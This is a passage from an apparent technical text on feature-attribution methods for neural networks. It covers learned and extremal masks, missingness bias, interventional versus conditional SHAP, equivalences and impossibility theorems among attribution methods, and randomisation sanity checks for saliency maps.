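The first term penalises every hidden pixel, so the best mask sharply lowers the score while hiding as little as possible. The preservation game minimises λ · Σ mi − f(Φ(x; m)) to find the smallest region that keeps the score high.

The search uses 300 steps of gradient descent. Each step back-propagates the gradient of the score to the mask and changes the mask slightly to lower the objective. Fong and Vedaldi call the method model-agnostic because it works with any architecture, but computing the gradients requires white-box access.

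In the running example with a baseline of zero, the score of a masked input is m1 + m2, capped at 1. With λ = 0.1, hiding both features lowers the deletion objective from 1 to 0.2, while hiding only one raises it to 1.1. The best deletion mask therefore hides both. The preservation game has many equally good solutions, because any mask with m1 + m2 = 1 keeps the full score, whether it keeps x1, x2 or half of each. A deletion mask thus has to cover all the redundant evidence, whereas a preservation mask can show one sufficient part and omit another.

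Saturation can also stop the search at its starting point. If the deletion game starts from the intact input (1, 1), the score is flat there and only the penalty for hiding features has a slope, so the mask never changes. Fong and Vedaldi instead start by blurring a circle in the middle of the image, just large enough to cause 99% of the drop in score that blurring the whole image would cause.

Without further restrictions, the search tends to find patterns that fool the network. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp artifacts in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Fong and Vedaldi therefore use a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, penalise differences between neighbouring values, and shift the image by a few pixels at random during the search. These measures make it hard for a mask to rely on fine patterns that work only at one exact position.

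For a photograph classified as "chocolate sauce", the resulting mask hid a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi covered each object by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more. More of the training images they looked at seemed to contain spoons than jars.

### Extremal perturbations

The weight λ sets an exchange rate between score and area, which have no common unit, and different values lead to different masks. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove this choice by fixing the area. For each fraction a of the image, they search for the smooth mask ma that keeps this fraction and gives the highest score. They then report the smallest area that reaches a target score f0:

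a* = min { a : f(Φ(x; ma)) ≥ f0 }.

The target is usually the score of the intact image. To enforce the area, the program sorts the mask's values and penalises their distance from a list of zeros followed by ones, in the proportion that gives the required area. This also pushes each value towards 0 or 1.

Fong and colleagues tried areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, with 1,600 steps for each. In one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the whole photograph. They interpret a mask of area a* as proof that no smaller mask would reach the target. This holds only if the search found the best mask for every area, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Because they tried only six areas, a result of 20% means only that the 10% mask the search found did not reach the target. In the running example, keeping x1 and keeping x2 are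 equally good solutions with an area of one half, but the method returns only one of them.

The table gives the number of runs for one image in the settings above. Learned masks need a backward pass as well as a forward pass at each step.

| Method | Runs of the model | Result for the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 442 | 0 for each feature |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 1 for each feature |
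| Learned deletion mask | 300, with gradients | Hides both features |
| Extremal perturbation | 9,600 for six areas, with gradients | Keeps one of the two |

### What to put in the hole

The filters in a convolutional network need a value at every position, so hidden pixels must be replaced rather than removed. The simplest replacements are a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image, all of which also serve as baselines for Integrated Gradients. Fong and Vedaldi found that constant colours and noise produced artifacts more easily than blur, because they create sharp contrasts.

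A replacement can add evidence as well as remove it. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an oval piece of a photograph appears on a plain background, a classifier may label it a balloon. In the voltage recordings, Chen and colleagues fill the window with zeros, but a full cycle at zero volts resembles a short power cut. Blur, by contrast, leaves some of the evidence in place. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) could still roughly tell what completely blurred photographs showed. When only a small region is blurred, a good classifier can often use the surroundings to make up for the lost detail.

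Images with grey squares or black patches are off-distribution, since the training data contain hardly any like them. The drop in score then reflects both the lost evidence and the network's response to an unfamiliar image, and the drop alone does not show how much each contributes.

Jain and colleagues studied this problem, which they call missingness bias, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. ResNet-50 classified a partly covered flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. With half the patches missing at random, its predictions for the whole set shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least salient patches first, so the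 loss of important evidence does not fully explain the changes. Other constant colours had similar effects, and blur reduced the bias without removing it.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), removing pixels at random can change a prediction more than removing them in an orderly way, because the scattered holes form a pattern of their own.

Missingness bias affects every method that fills holes in this way, including LIME. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed only slightly more than random ones would. In a test that blacked out the highest-ranked patches, neither LIME nor learned masks did noticeably better than a random ranking. But this test has the same bias, so the result does not prove the rankings were wrong.

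Training the network on images with half the patches blacked out largely removed the problem, because such images were then familiar. But the explanations then describe the retrained network, which may use different evidence from the original.

### Filling the hole with plausible content

Another solution is to replace the hidden part with something that could really have been there. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, call their version prediction difference analysis. It compares the class probability p(c | x) with the average probability over plausible contents v of the hidden part:

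p(c | x without i) = Σv P(xi = v | the rest of x) · p(c | x with xi = v).

The attribution is the difference p(c | x) − p(c | x without i), and a negative value counts as evidence against the class. Averaging over many replacement contents for every patch is slow. The review *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) reports an average of 70 minutes per explanation for VGG-16, even on a graphics processor.

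Later methods fill the hole with realistic content from a generative model. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) combines this with a learned mask in a method called FIDO, which learns a probability of being dropped for each pixel. At each step, the program draws a mask from these probabilities, fills the hole with the generative model, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. On a photograph of a fish, FIDO also highlighted parts of the net around it, which suggests that the classifier used the context.

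Filling the masked region with plausible content can restore what the mask removed. If the mask hides a dog's head, a good generative model may draw another one from the visible body. The score then hardly changes, although the classifier may have relied on the head. A poor generative model instead produces new artifacts, which can change the score. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), LIME with generated content was more robust than ordinary LIME on photographs of scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, which the generative model could also fill well. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) criticises generative models for constraining the filled-in content too much. It proposes knockoffs instead, which are synthetic features with the same correlations as the real ones but no extra information about the label.

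Deleting a word from a text may leave an unnatural sentence. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, instead swap each token for others with similar embeddings. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so they sample several answers to the original and altered prompts and test whether the two sets differ in meaning by more than chance. In one of their examples, legal advice was sensitive to a person's name. Swapping in a similar token does not measure the effect of removing the original, because if the model treats two synonyms alike, swapping them has no effect even when the answer depends on the word.

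### Interventional and conditional SHAP

SHAP faces the same choice when it computes v(S), the score with only the features in S present. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of averaging over the missing features:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(xS, X′rest) ], where the missing values X′rest come from reference data, whatever the values in S are.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | XS = xS ], where the average covers only cases that match the known values.

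KernelSHAP implements the interventional version by filling in the hidden features from background rows. If the known feature is an age of 20, a background row may supply 30 years of work experience. The conditional version rules out such records, but it requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, and errors in that estimate affect the attributions. In general, the two versions agree only if the features are independent.

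Aas and colleagues (2019) and Frye and colleagues (2020) favour conditional filling because a model's output on impossible records is weak evidence of how it handles real ones. Janzing and colleagues (2020) defend interventional filling. They argue that an explanation of a model concerns what happens when someone changes its inputs, and that conditional filling gives credit to features that the model does not use.

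A small example supports both sides. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The models x1 and x1 + 10(x1 − x2) then give the same output on every real record. The table shows their Shapley values at the input (1, 1).

| Model | Filling | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| x1 | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x1 + 10(x1 − x2) | Interventional | 5.5 | −5 |
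| x1 + 10(x1 − x2) | Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the model x1, conditional filling gives credit to a feature that is not in the formula, and for the other model, interventional filling produces two large opposing contributions that come entirely from records that never occur. Interventional values are the ones needed to learn how the function uses its inputs, perhaps to repair it, while conditional values are needed to learn what information the predictions carry on real data, including information that one feature reveals about another. Both are called SHAP values, so the name does not show which kind was computed.

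### Dropping tokens from a transformer

With a vision transformer, a program can remove an image region without replacing it. Each image patch is a separate token, and attention works with any number of tokens, so the program can delete the region's tokens before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their original positions.

Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. When they dropped tokens, ViT-S often kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and its predictions did not shift towards a few unrelated classes. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one, such as a change from flatworm to sea slug. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also shows partly masked images that vision transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50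 does not.

Dropping tokens explains only part of the advantage. With black patches, ViT-S already showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced it further. Training ViT-S with half the tokens missing hardly changed its behaviour, which suggests that the ordinary network already handled missing tokens well. LIME explanations that drop tokens agree perfectly across fill colours because they use no fill colour, so this agreement is not evidence of accuracy. The test that removes the highest-ranked patches provides better evidence. Removing patches in the order given by LIME's explanation of ViT-S changed predictions faster than using a random ranking or an explanation made for ResNet-50.

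Dropping tokens does not work with learned masks, because the gradient search for a mask needs values between 0 and 1 and a token is either present or absent. When a superpixel covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the patch's whole token, which removes slightly more than the superpixel.

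## When different methods compute the same thing, and what none can guarantee

The methods described so far give the same feature of the same small network attributions ranging from 0 to 1. The table lists them for the running example, f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | Attribution of each feature | Inputs that determine it |
|---|---|---|
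| Gradient, gradient times input, Grad-CAM | 0 | (1, 1) |
| LRP, basic or epsilon rule | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Single-feature occlusion | 0 | (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| LIME, default image kernel | About 0.001 | All four masks, with almost no weight on (0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | 0.08 | Noisy copies of (1, 1) |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | All four masks |
| KernelSHAP | 0.5 | All four masks |
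| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.5 | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Sobol indices | 1/3 alone, 2/3 in total | All four masks |
| RISE | 1 | The masks that keep the feature |
| Learned deletion mask | Hides both | Partly and fully hidden inputs |
| Extremal perturbation | Keeps one of the two | Partly and fully hidden inputs |

The score is below 1 only where x1 + x2 is less than 1. Gradients, LRP and single-feature occlusion use no input from that region, so they give 0. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP include the baseline, where the score is 0, and divide the difference of 1 equally between x1 and x2. SmoothGrad and LIME can give any value in between, depending on how much weight they give to inputs near the baseline.

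### One formula for several backward methods

Some of these agreements hold for whole classes of networks. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show that gradient times input, LRP's epsilon rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule differ only in the factor they use at each activation function. Write h for the activation function, z for the value that enters it and z′ for the value that enters it at the baseline. The factors are

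- gradient times input: the slope h′(z),
- epsilon rule: h(z) / z,
- Rescale rule: (h(z) − h(z′)) / (z − z′).

For LRP, the proof goes backward one layer at a time. Suppose the relevance of each neuron j is its activation h(zj) times some multiplier mj. This is true at the output, where the multiplier is 1. If ε is negligible, the rule gives neuron i, whose activation is xi,

Ri = xi · Σj wij · (h(zj) / zj) · mj,

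which is again an activation times a multiplier. The multipliers therefore obey the ordinary chain rule, with h(z)/z in place of the slope. For a ReLU, h(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, exactly like the slope. The epsilon rule thus equals gradient times input whenever all the activation functions are ReLUs. Sarpong and Commey list this result for networks without biases, but the proof works with biases too, as long as they stay in zj and absorb their share of the relevance.

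DeepLIFT does need the restriction. Without biases, an all-zero baseline makes z′ zero at every neuron, and DeepLIFT's factor becomes the same as LRP's. Integrated Gradients also gives the same result. Scaling the input of such a network scales every activation, so the same ReLUs stay active along the whole line from zero to the input, and the slopes don't change. All four methods therefore agree in a ReLU network without biases. They differ on the running example because it has biases.

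DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients also differ when a network multiplies activations. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2). At (3, 2), with a zero baseline, the score is 4. Applying DeepLIFT's Rescale factors to the ReLUs and the ordinary slopes to the product gives each feature 4, so the attributions sum to 8. Those from Integrated Gradients sum to 4, as completeness requires.

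*Playing the Network Backward* points out that the alpha-beta rule does not fit this formula. The rule's special case without negative relevance, the z⁺ rule, computes the same thing as Excitation Backprop, which its inventors defined as a random walk through the network.

### Integrated Gradients as a Shapley value

Integrated Gradients is the Aumann-Shapley value, an extension of the Shapley value to continuous quantities that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain the connection by dividing each feature's change from the baseline to the input into m small steps and treating every step as a separate player. A step's Shapley value is its average effect on the model's output when the steps are added in random order. With many steps, almost every order changes all the features at about the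 same pace, so the path stays close to the straight line from the baseline to the input. If the model is smooth, the Shapley values of a feature's steps therefore add up to its Integrated Gradients attribution in the limit of large m.

In the running example at (3, 1), even a coarse split changes the Shapley values from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25, which match Integrated Gradients. If we split the change in x1 into three steps of size 1 and leave the change in x2 as one step, whichever step comes first produces the whole score, and three of the four steps belong to x1.

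Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ on smooth functions too. For the cube of x1 + x2 at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the 5 to 1 ratio from Integrated Gradients a bit more principled. They also note that switching pixels on one at a time from a black baseline, as the Shapley calculation does, creates less realistic images than the darkened photographs along the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients.

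They also correct a uniqueness claim by Lundberg and Lee, whose list of properties for the Shapley value leaves out symmetry. A method that always adds the features in the same order, with x3 last, is complete and consistent, yet for x1 · x2 · x3, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zero, it gives the whole score to x3. Symmetry therefore has to be a separate requirement.

Two methods that both compute "Shapley values" can also disagree. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model that used only three of the ten features in data on 442 diabetes patients. Conditional Shapley values, which average the model's output over matching training records, gave nonzero attributions to the seven unused features. If tiny noise makes every entry in a patient's record unique, any single entry identifies that patient. The first feature added in each order then gets the entire difference between the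 patient's prediction and the average prediction, so all ten features get the same attribution.

### SmoothGrad and a continuous form of LIME

Agarwal and colleagues connect a gradient method with a surrogate method. Their variant of LIME, called C-LIME, draws altered inputs from the same normal distribution as SmoothGrad and fits a linear model to the scores, with no sample weights and no penalty. As the number of samples grows, both methods approach

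ai = cov(Xi, f(X)) / σ²,

where X is a noisy copy of the input, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and cov is the covariance. For C-LIME, this is the standard formula for a regression slope when the features vary independently. For SmoothGrad, it follows from Stein's lemma, which holds for normally distributed noise:

cov(Xi, f(X)) = σ² · E[∂f/∂Xi].

Dividing by σ² leaves the average slope, which SmoothGrad estimates. Someone with only black-box access can therefore approximate SmoothGrad by regression, but this takes more samples. Agarwal and colleagues derive a sufficient number of samples that grows with d log d for C-LIME, where d is the number of features, and only with log d for SmoothGrad. In their experiments both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, but SmoothGrad still converged faster. The equivalence does not cover ordinary LIME, which switches features off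 completely.

### Why linear models remove the disagreement

On a linear model, f(x) = w1x1 + … + wnxn + b, the choice of neighbourhood does not matter. Hiding feature i, by setting it to its baseline value x′i, lowers the score by wi(xi − x′i) whatever else is hidden. Occlusion, KernelSHAP and LIME with masks and no penalty therefore all return this amount. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also return it, because the slope is wi everywhere, as do gradient times input and the epsilon rule if the baseline is zero. RISE returns half this amount plus a constant that is the same for every feature. The raw gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return wi.

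This last difference is in what the scores mean. Ancona and colleagues describe a person whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so the first accounts for most of the capital. But the slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second.

Outside linear models, some disagreement is unavoidable. One might want the attributions of any group of features to add up to the drop in score when the whole group is hidden. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for occlusion and the four backward methods they studied, this holds only if the model behaves linearly. In the running example, it would require both attributions to be 0 and also to add up to 1.

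Agreement between methods on a linear model also doesn't show that the features they highlight are associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose x1 is a signal plus noise and x2 is the noise alone. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal perfectly, and all these methods can give x2 a large attribution although x2 alone is uninformative about the signal. The model does use x2, so the attribution is misleading only if someone reads it as evidence that x2 is associated with the outcome.

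### Explaining by removing features

There are two general accounts of why so many methods resemble one another. *Explaining by Removing* covers 26 methods, including SHAP, LIME and learned masks, all of which measure a feature's influence by simulating its absence. According to its shorter companion, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), three choices define each method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it analyses (such as the score for one input or the error on a dataset), and how it summarises the results. The first two choices produce a function v that assigns a number to every set of features.

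For the running example, v is 0 for the empty set and 1 for each of the other three. Every removal method starts from these same four numbers:

- Occlusion takes the loss from removing a feature last, v(both) − v(other feature) = 0.
- Adding a feature to the empty set gives v(feature) − v(neither) = 1.
- The Shapley value averages these two, which gives 0.5.
- RISE averages v over the sets that contain the feature, which gives 1.

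The methods give different results here only because they summarise v differently. Two people who both use SHAP can get different results for other reasons, such as using different background rows. The framework helps to find the source of a difference, but it cannot show which choice is better, and it doesn't cover methods that don't remove features, such as the plain gradient.

### Explaining by approximating the function

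In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat eight methods, some based on gradients and others on removal, as linear approximations of the network that differ in which altered inputs they use and in whether the linear model has to match the network's scores or its slopes on those inputs.

| Method | Altered inputs | Quantity to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Input plus normal noise | Slopes |
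| Gradient | The same, with the noise shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Input plus normal noise | Scores |
| Integrated Gradients | Input times a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Input times a factor approaching 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Masks, weighted by LIME's kernel | Scores |
| KernelSHAP | Masks, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Scores |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Scores |

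The rows for slopes follow because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere, and the constant that best matches a varying quantity in squared error is its average. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are such averages. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided back-propagation do not fit the scheme.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest maximum error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its maximum error is at least d on some other neighbourhood. This is because the explanation is itself a linear model, so its error must reach d at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood containing that input.

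On the four masked inputs in the running example, a linear model's predictions for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its predictions for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network's scores sum to 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so any linear model must be off by at least 0.25 on at least one input. LIME with equal weights has a largest error of 0.25, the smallest possible, while KernelSHAP's largest error is 0.5. The gradient's flat surrogate is exact at three inputs and off by 1 at the baseline.

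The bad neighbourhood in the theorem may not matter to anyone, but the theorem is useful in practice because it makes people consider which altered inputs an explanation should cover. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. When they set unimportant features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input identified those features best. When they added small noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

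Han and colleagues propose choosing a method whose explanation recovers the model exactly when the model is linear. For continuous data this favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, because the others return the weight times the input, wᵢxᵢ, instead of the weight wᵢ. Someone who asks about contributions, like the investor above, has no reason to accept that preference. Han and colleagues have a stronger argument against using masks on continuous data. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so hiding x = 1 by setting it to 0 doesn't change the output, although the slope at x = 1 is about −3.14.

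### What a complete attribution leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions do not, in general, show what would happen if a feature changed a little, although people often read them that way. Three models, each with a single feature, show the problem. With input x = 1 and baseline 0, completeness alone fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0).

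| Model | Close to x = 1 | Gradient | Any complete attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Rises | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | Falls | −1 | 1 |
| 3 − 5x up to 0.5, then x | Rises | 1 | −2 |

The first two models have the same attribution but behave in opposite ways near the input. The first and third are identical near the input, but their attributions have opposite signs.

The theorem extends this to many features and covers every method that is complete and linear. Linearity here means only that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends on its own function alone. The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of feature values the user asks about, and that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable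 size meet the second assumption.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model behaves that way and has that number as its attribution. Suppose a user applies a fixed rule to the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise rising models at least 70% of the time, its guaranteed success rate on falling models cannot exceed 30%, which a weighted coin can match.

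SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy their axioms, but the theorem shows that those axioms do not make an attribution informative about nearby changes. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem differently, as saying that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival, which the values alone do not establish.

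The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients for which the sign of the attribution contradicts the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. To check whether trained networks are better behaved, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well each method predicted whether slightly raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually read a heatmap by regions, so that result is less damaging to the methods than it sounds.

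### Questions that escape the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes to the input, the gradient perfectly separates sensitive from insensitive features. Their impossibility results also don't apply to linear models, or to the question completeness was designed for, which is how to divide the difference between the score and the baseline's score among the features. The answer to that question still depends on a preference about how to share credit.

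For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of a feature, and the user wants to detect whether it moves by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n,

and never raise a false alarm about a feature with no effect. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give about 92%. The cost grows exponentially when features change together, and ten features already require about 20,000 queries.

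Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the negative results to the gradient itself. They represent everything the user knows about the model as a class of possible functions. An explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of predictions that the original prediction had left possible. The gradient fails this test for differentiable functions in general, because one can bend a function inside a tiny region around the input to give it any gradient there without changing its predictions on the sample. The gradient passes if there is a limit on how fast slopes can change, because it then constrains the function across a whole neighbourhood. The negative result does not contradict the positive result of Bilodeau and colleagues, which allows the neighbourhood to be as small as necessary.

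SHAP fails for decision trees of unlimited depth but passes if the depth is limited. Interventional SHAP values depend only on the average score and on inputs that share at least one value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can put each sampled input in a tiny leaf that contains none of those inputs, so it can predict anything there without changing the SHAP values. Günther and colleagues conclude that an explanation should come with evidence about the model, such as how stable its slopes are. Their standard for positive results is low, since an explanation counts as informative if it rules out a few patterns in a small region. Their theory covers only tabular data.

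*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. In the running example, a group containing both features would get the full score of 1, which would not need to be split between them. The method requires building a new network that predicts from such groups, so it does not explain an existing model.

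*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retrained models and complete (ordering every pair of features) all at once. The proof was checked in the proof language Lean. If two columns carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a network that relies on the first, while another produces one that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to both networks has to order the columns differently for each, so it can't be stable. The paper proposes combining attributions from many models and leaving such pairs unranked.

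## Tests of whether an explanation reflects the model

The impossibility theorems describe what can go wrong for some model, so they do not settle whether a given heatmap is faithful to a given network. Researchers test this experimentally, but they seldom have a correct answer to compare the heatmap with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered to a network would not need to estimate their importance. A person can outline the dog in a photograph, but the network may have recognised it by its lead. If a heatmap highlights the lead, we cannot tell from the outline whether the method is wrong or the network really uses the lead.

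A heatmap's plausibility is weak evidence that it reflects the model. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses neither a network nor training data, yet its output closely resembles the heatmaps of several attribution methods and often covers the parts of a photograph that seem relevant to the class. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues reported in *Robust Explainability* (2021) that people still usually judged heatmaps by eye.

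### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 steps, from output to input, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. If a heatmap looks the same for this network and one trained on the correct labels, it cannot describe how images relate to labels.

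Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided back-propagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed even with random weights in every layer, which fits the proof that guided back-propagation approximately reproduces the input image.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With a black baseline, both methods give black pixels no attribution, whatever the weights are. On a handwritten digit with a black background, the maps of any two networks therefore agree on most of the image.

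Even an untrained convolutional network can give an explanation that shows edges. Suppose the network has one layer with a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The slope for a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. This pattern of active positions is the same throughout a uniform area, so the slopes there are equal, but it changes at an edge, so the slopes change too.

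### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may well do so too. In that case, the similarity between the two maps is not evidence for or against the method.

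Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. Gradient and guided back-propagation maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for one with random weights. This disproves the claim that guided back-propagation is always independent of the weights. However, they judged example maps by eye, and a method can reveal which object a network responds to without revealing which class that object supports.

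Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the test rewards noise. A common measure of how alike two maps are, the structural similarity index (SSIM), contains the factor

(2σAB + C) / (σA² + σB² + C),

where σA² and σB² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σAB is their covariance and C is a small constant. With variances of 0.05 and C = 0.0009, a common choice for maps scaled from 0 to 1, two identical patches give 1 and two unrelated patches of noise give 0.009. A method that ignored the network and returned new random numbers each time would get almost the best possible result. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so they have an advantage here that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

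Randomising the top layers also leaves much of a network's behaviour unchanged. If the remaining trained layers do not respond to a pixel, no later layer can use it, and a faithful heatmap should leave it blank before and after randomisation. Large activations tend to stay influential too. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons connect to the same neuron through random weights, and one group's activations are at least ten times the other's. When the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group matches it in at most about 3% of cases. In a ResNet, the connections that skip a layer also carry the original signal past the random weights. Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful heatmap should hardly have changed.

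They also compared methods by blurring the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 photographs. Guided back-propagation and several forms of LRP lowered the networks' outputs more than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did, which contradicts the ranking from the randomisation test. Several of them had developed LRP, but their argument about noise does not depend on preferring it. They recommend using the randomisation test only to pass or fail methods, not to rank those that pass. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, likewise treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

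### Revised randomisation tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and randomises the network from the first layer upward so that trained early layers cannot preserve the old pattern. Averaging made gradients and SmoothGrad do worse, as the objection about noise predicts. But noise that averaging can remove explains only a small part of the largest gap between methods, which shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.

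The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and does not measure similarity at all. It sorts the attributions into bins by size, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and returns the relative increase:

(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before.

If 70% of the pixels fall into one of four bins and 10% into each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. An even spread has an entropy of 1.39, so a change from the first histogram to the second gives a result of 0.47, the relative increase in entropy. Hedström and colleagues expect a positive result from a faithful method, because a random network has no structure to explain. But the histogram does not record where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of both maps would leave the result unchanged.

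Whether an explanation method passes a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the maps that SplitLRP, an LRP variant, produced before and after. The maps were practically identical by rank correlation (about 1.00), but their SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, combines the efficient test with a comparison of the trained network's maps for two classes. This comparison does not require an implausible random network, but similar maps do not necessarily indicate a fault, because both classes can depend on the same part of an image.

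### Deleting and inserting features

Deletion and insertion tests leave the network unchanged and alter its input. Deletion removes features, most important first, and insertion adds them to the baseline in the same order. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly in deletion and rise quickly in insertion, so a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve indicate a good ranking.

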